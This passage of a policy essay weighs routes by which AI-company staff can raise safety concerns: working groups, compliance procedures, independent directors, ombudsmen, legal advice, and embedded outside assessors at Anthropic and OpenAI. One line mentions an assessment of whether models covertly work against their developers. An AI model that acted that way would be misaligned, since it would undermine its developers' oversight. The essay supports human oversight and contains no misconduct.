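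It is less clear whether discussion is easier for the person raising a concern. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that they usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, before trying anything official. That suggests people find discussion the easier way to start, though he is describing people who eventually approached a journalist. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that staff who object loudly get results partly because AI companies are afraid of losing talent. If he is right, discussion is easiest for the researchers whom rivals most want to hire.

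The dismissals at OpenAI probably made speaking up riskier for everyone there. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three researchers expressed this fear in their letter. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express. Even if they are right about these three, an employee deciding whether to speak has to guess how managers will later describe what she said. If she speaks in a discussion, she usually has no case number or dated report with which to dispute their description.

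### The case against, and some replies

A working group can agree with a concern without acting on it. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo suggested to Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. He told The New York Times that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. That was a conversation with one executive, and Altman may remember it differently. Eight people in a working group can respond the same way, by thanking the evaluator, agreeing that longer tests would be desirable and moving on to the next item. She might find that harder to contest than a refusal, because nobody has disagreed with her.

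Defenders of working groups can reasonably reply that a compliance office can also receive a concern and fail to act on it. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns, so a working group that had to reply within three days would be better for an evaluator with a concern than the company's formal channel is. Most working groups, however, have no such deadline.

Speaking to a group also reveals her identity to eight people from several departments, any of whom may mention it to the head of product. This matters less in her case, because even an anonymous report would point to her. Anonymity can even hurt her later, because an employee who claims retaliation normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected she had spoken. But an anonymous hotline is much safer than a meeting for a concern that hundreds of people could have noticed.

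Delay is a more serious problem. A working group that meets monthly may not discuss an employee's concern about a test until after the launch. The group can also discourage her from going elsewhere, because colleagues may think it disloyal to call a regulator while they are still considering her concern. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" accepts that staff should use an adequate internal process before going public, and a company could claim that its working group is such a process. The group's charter should therefore state that staff may go to a regulator or director at any time.

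The last objection is that a company can tell journalists and legislators it has a cross-team safety group where staff speak freely, even if the group has no duty to respond to anyone. It can also advertise a hotline that nobody trusts, but a formal procedure at least contains promises that someone can check. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly called for much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that companies follow their own safety policies. A working group's private minutes can't provide that assurance.

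Both cases can be accepted if the two routes serve different concerns, with disagreements going to the working group and wrongdoing to the formal procedure. The Right to Warn letter lists an anonymous process and a culture of open criticism as separate principles, which fits this view. This is only mild support, because people writing to companies they distrust will naturally ask for several things at once.

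Splitting cases between a working group and investigators works when the reporter knows which kind of concern she has. If she takes a falsified document to the working group, its members may alert the person who falsified it by asking him about it. If she takes a disagreement to the investigators, she may antagonize a manager who did nothing wrong. She needs to be able to raise a concern with either group and have it transferred to the other without losing the date she first raised it.

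### Step by step

The table compares a working group that has no special rules with a well-written formal procedure. Few companies' procedures have everything in the third column.

| Step | Working group | Formal procedure | Can the group take this over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any worry, including a lawful but dangerous decision | Breaches of law or policy, and sometimes safety concerns | Yes, for disagreements about risk |
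| Anonymity | None in a meeting | Anonymous reports with two-way messages | Only if it adds written intake |
| Technical skill | High, if members see the logs | Low, unless the office consults experts | Yes |
| Duty to investigate | None | Yes for misconduct; perhaps only a review for safety concerns | The technical question, but not the conduct of named people |
| Deadline | None; often the next meeting | Days to acknowledge, weeks or months to answer | Yes, and it could be faster |
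| Protection | Depends on who the members are and which law applies | A written ban on retaliation and a clearer claim in court | No |
| Record | Minutes that the steering group may edit | A dated case file | Only if the reporter can check and correct the entry |
| Route past executives | Through the steering group, if at all | Sometimes to a director | Only if its charter gives one |

A working group's main advantage over a formal procedure is its technical judgement, and it could also be quicker. A company could add most of the other features of a formal procedure to the group's charter, but the result would be a formal procedure with a panel of experts.

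A simpler arrangement would be for the compliance office to manage the case file and the deadline while the working group judges the technical question. The evaluator would send one note, without first having to decide whether she was accusing anyone. Compliance would open a case that day and pass the technical question to two group members with no stake in the launch, who would stop their other work and have three days to review the logs. If they found that four days had been enough, they would explain why in writing. If they noticed that the launch documents claimed ten days, they would refer the discrepancy back to compliance for investigation and not question anyone themselves.

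Under this arrangement, concerns still go no further than people who work for the chief executive. If the head of product rejects the reviewers' advice, the evaluator needs a way to raise the concern outside management.

### A right to reach independent directors

The simplest solution is a rule that lets any employee send a concern, in their own words, to a named independent director. The rule achieves little if directors can ignore the message, but they can't study every complaint in the week before a launch. A company therefore has to decide which concerns directors must answer.

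A working group could decide that a concern is serious without requiring a majority of its members to agree. In an example with invented figures, a group has eight members who judge separately, each with a 30% chance of recognising a serious concern as serious and a 5% chance of mistaking a minor one for serious.

| Members who must support escalation | Chance that a serious concern goes up | Chance that a minor one does |
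|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 34% |
| Two | 74% | 6% |
| Five (a majority) | 6% | Almost zero |

Under a majority rule, almost no serious concerns that are hard to recognise would reach the directors. If the support of two members were enough, about three-quarters of them would, while most minor concerns still would not. Real members influence one another, particularly when an executive is present, so the two-member rule would have a smaller advantage unless members gave their views privately before the discussion.

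A concern with two supporters could require a reply before the launch, and the evaluator would keep the right to write on her own. The company could also send the case to the director automatically if no named executive had answered by the deadline. As the earlier calculation about two channels showed, this helps most if nobody who controls the working group also controls what the director reads.

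### Ombudsmen and outside advice

An ombudsman hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do about them. Some organisations employ their own, and others hire one from outside. Under the standards of the International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, ombudsmen stay independent of line management, take no side and don't conduct formal investigations or make binding decisions.

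An ombudsman could tell a director that someone doubted a safety test was long enough, without naming the evaluator. If four people from one department complained about shortened tests within a year, the ombudsman might be the only person who had heard from all four, and could report the pattern even if none of them wanted to make a formal complaint.

Confidentiality has a legal drawback. Under the association's standards, telling an ombudsman about a problem does not put the organisation on notice of it. If the company later demoted the evaluator, it could argue that she had never reported anything to it. She also cannot be sure that the conversation would stay secret in a lawsuit. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a special privilege for what employees tell a company's ombudsman. She should therefore use the ombudsman for help and make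 her report elsewhere.

The standards let an ombudsman break confidentiality when there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm. The profession did not have in mind cases like a launch next week with a 5% chance of serious harm. The company should agree with the ombudsman in advance on whether such a case qualifies, and tell staff what they decided.

An outside ombudsman whose contract the chief executive renews every year has a financial reason to soften criticism. A longer contract that only the independent directors could end would largely remove that incentive.

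Legal advice gives the evaluator someone on her side, which a neutral person can't be. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free, confidential advice line for workers worried about wrongdoing, and the law protects disclosures a worker makes while getting legal advice. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That would cover a falsified launch document, but it would not clearly cover logs from a short but lawful test. A company could close this gap by promising in writing that staff may show any safety material to their own lawyer, and by paying for a few hours with a lawyer the employee picks.

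Technical advice is harder to get. AIWI's expert service can't see confidential material, and an employee who asks a friend risks a leak inquiry. According to Hindustan Times, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's reason for dismissing him was that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". A company could approve a channel for outside advice. For example, its independent directors might appoint three outside testers, bind them to secrecy, and let any employee show them logs without asking a manager. An evaluator could then get a competent opinion in a day or two. The testers would have no power over the launch, but the head of product would find their written opinion harder to dismiss than the evaluator's own.

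### Embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside experts see much of this material to assess the companies' models and safeguards. Neither arrangement is a whistleblowing channel, but an employee whom management has ignored might well consider talking to an embedded assessor, because the assessor knows the subject, works near the staff and can publish.

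Outside evaluators also want to talk to staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR said investigators would need, among other things, to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, of which Apollo Research's has the best-known rules on staff.

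The table sets out the two arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from CNA and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI terms come from NPR, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
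| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
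| Using what staff say | No separate rule reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence, and Apollo can explain their effect |

The rule about unapproved staff would undermine someone's attempt to avoid her manager. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI and was not on the list, approaching Apollo would reveal to the company that she had something to tell an outsider, a few weeks after it dismissed three colleagues in a dispute about outside contact.

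The rule on publication is better justified, because staff can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company may fairly object to hearsay in an assessor's report. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a small incentive to respond. But the company can't confirm a statement without learning what it is. If only five people knew that the test had stopped early, the request for confirmation might identify the evaluator.

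Critics mainly objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise in September to give assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said staff "help you find your blind spots". Korbak said auditors needed the same access as employees and should not be "hired to do a specific job". Balesni said that in the week he left, he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

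OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. The first part of the reply is reasonable, since these are pilots that no law required. The assurance about unlisted employees helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for the evaluator, because nobody outside her team knows she has anything to say.

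Another obstacle for her would be that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. A hacking test ending six days early is a matter of practice, and it falls outside Apollo's four claims unless it bears on covert behaviour by the model.

She would have an easier time at Anthropic, because METR's work covers the company's practices and she could describe the test to METR's staff as she would to a colleague. METR also publishes fairly quickly. It released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report within three weeks of the October announcement, though neither review was a response to an employee's complaint.

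Korbak and his colleagues were concerned about model architecture. An Anthropic employee with the same concern would find it harder to raise with METR, because staff are not ordinarily allowed to share architectural details with it. Anthropic fears leaks, since assessors may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, it tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. An employee who thinks a new architecture is dangerous would therefore need Anthropic's approval to share the details with METR.

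Even METR has no duty to investigate the evaluator's concern, reply by a deadline or protect her job, and telling METR would probably not count as a protected disclosure under most of the laws that might apply to her. The companies also choose their assessors, and an assessor that hopes for another contract may hesitate to annoy the company that hired it.

Both companies could fix much of this with a short addition to their agreements. It would let any employee raise a safety concern privately with an assessor, and bar the company from asking who had done so. It would also let the assessor pass the concern to an independent director, who would have to answer before the launch. The assessor would not need to publish anything or reveal an architecture to a competitor. The evaluator should still send a dated copy to a recipient the law recognises.
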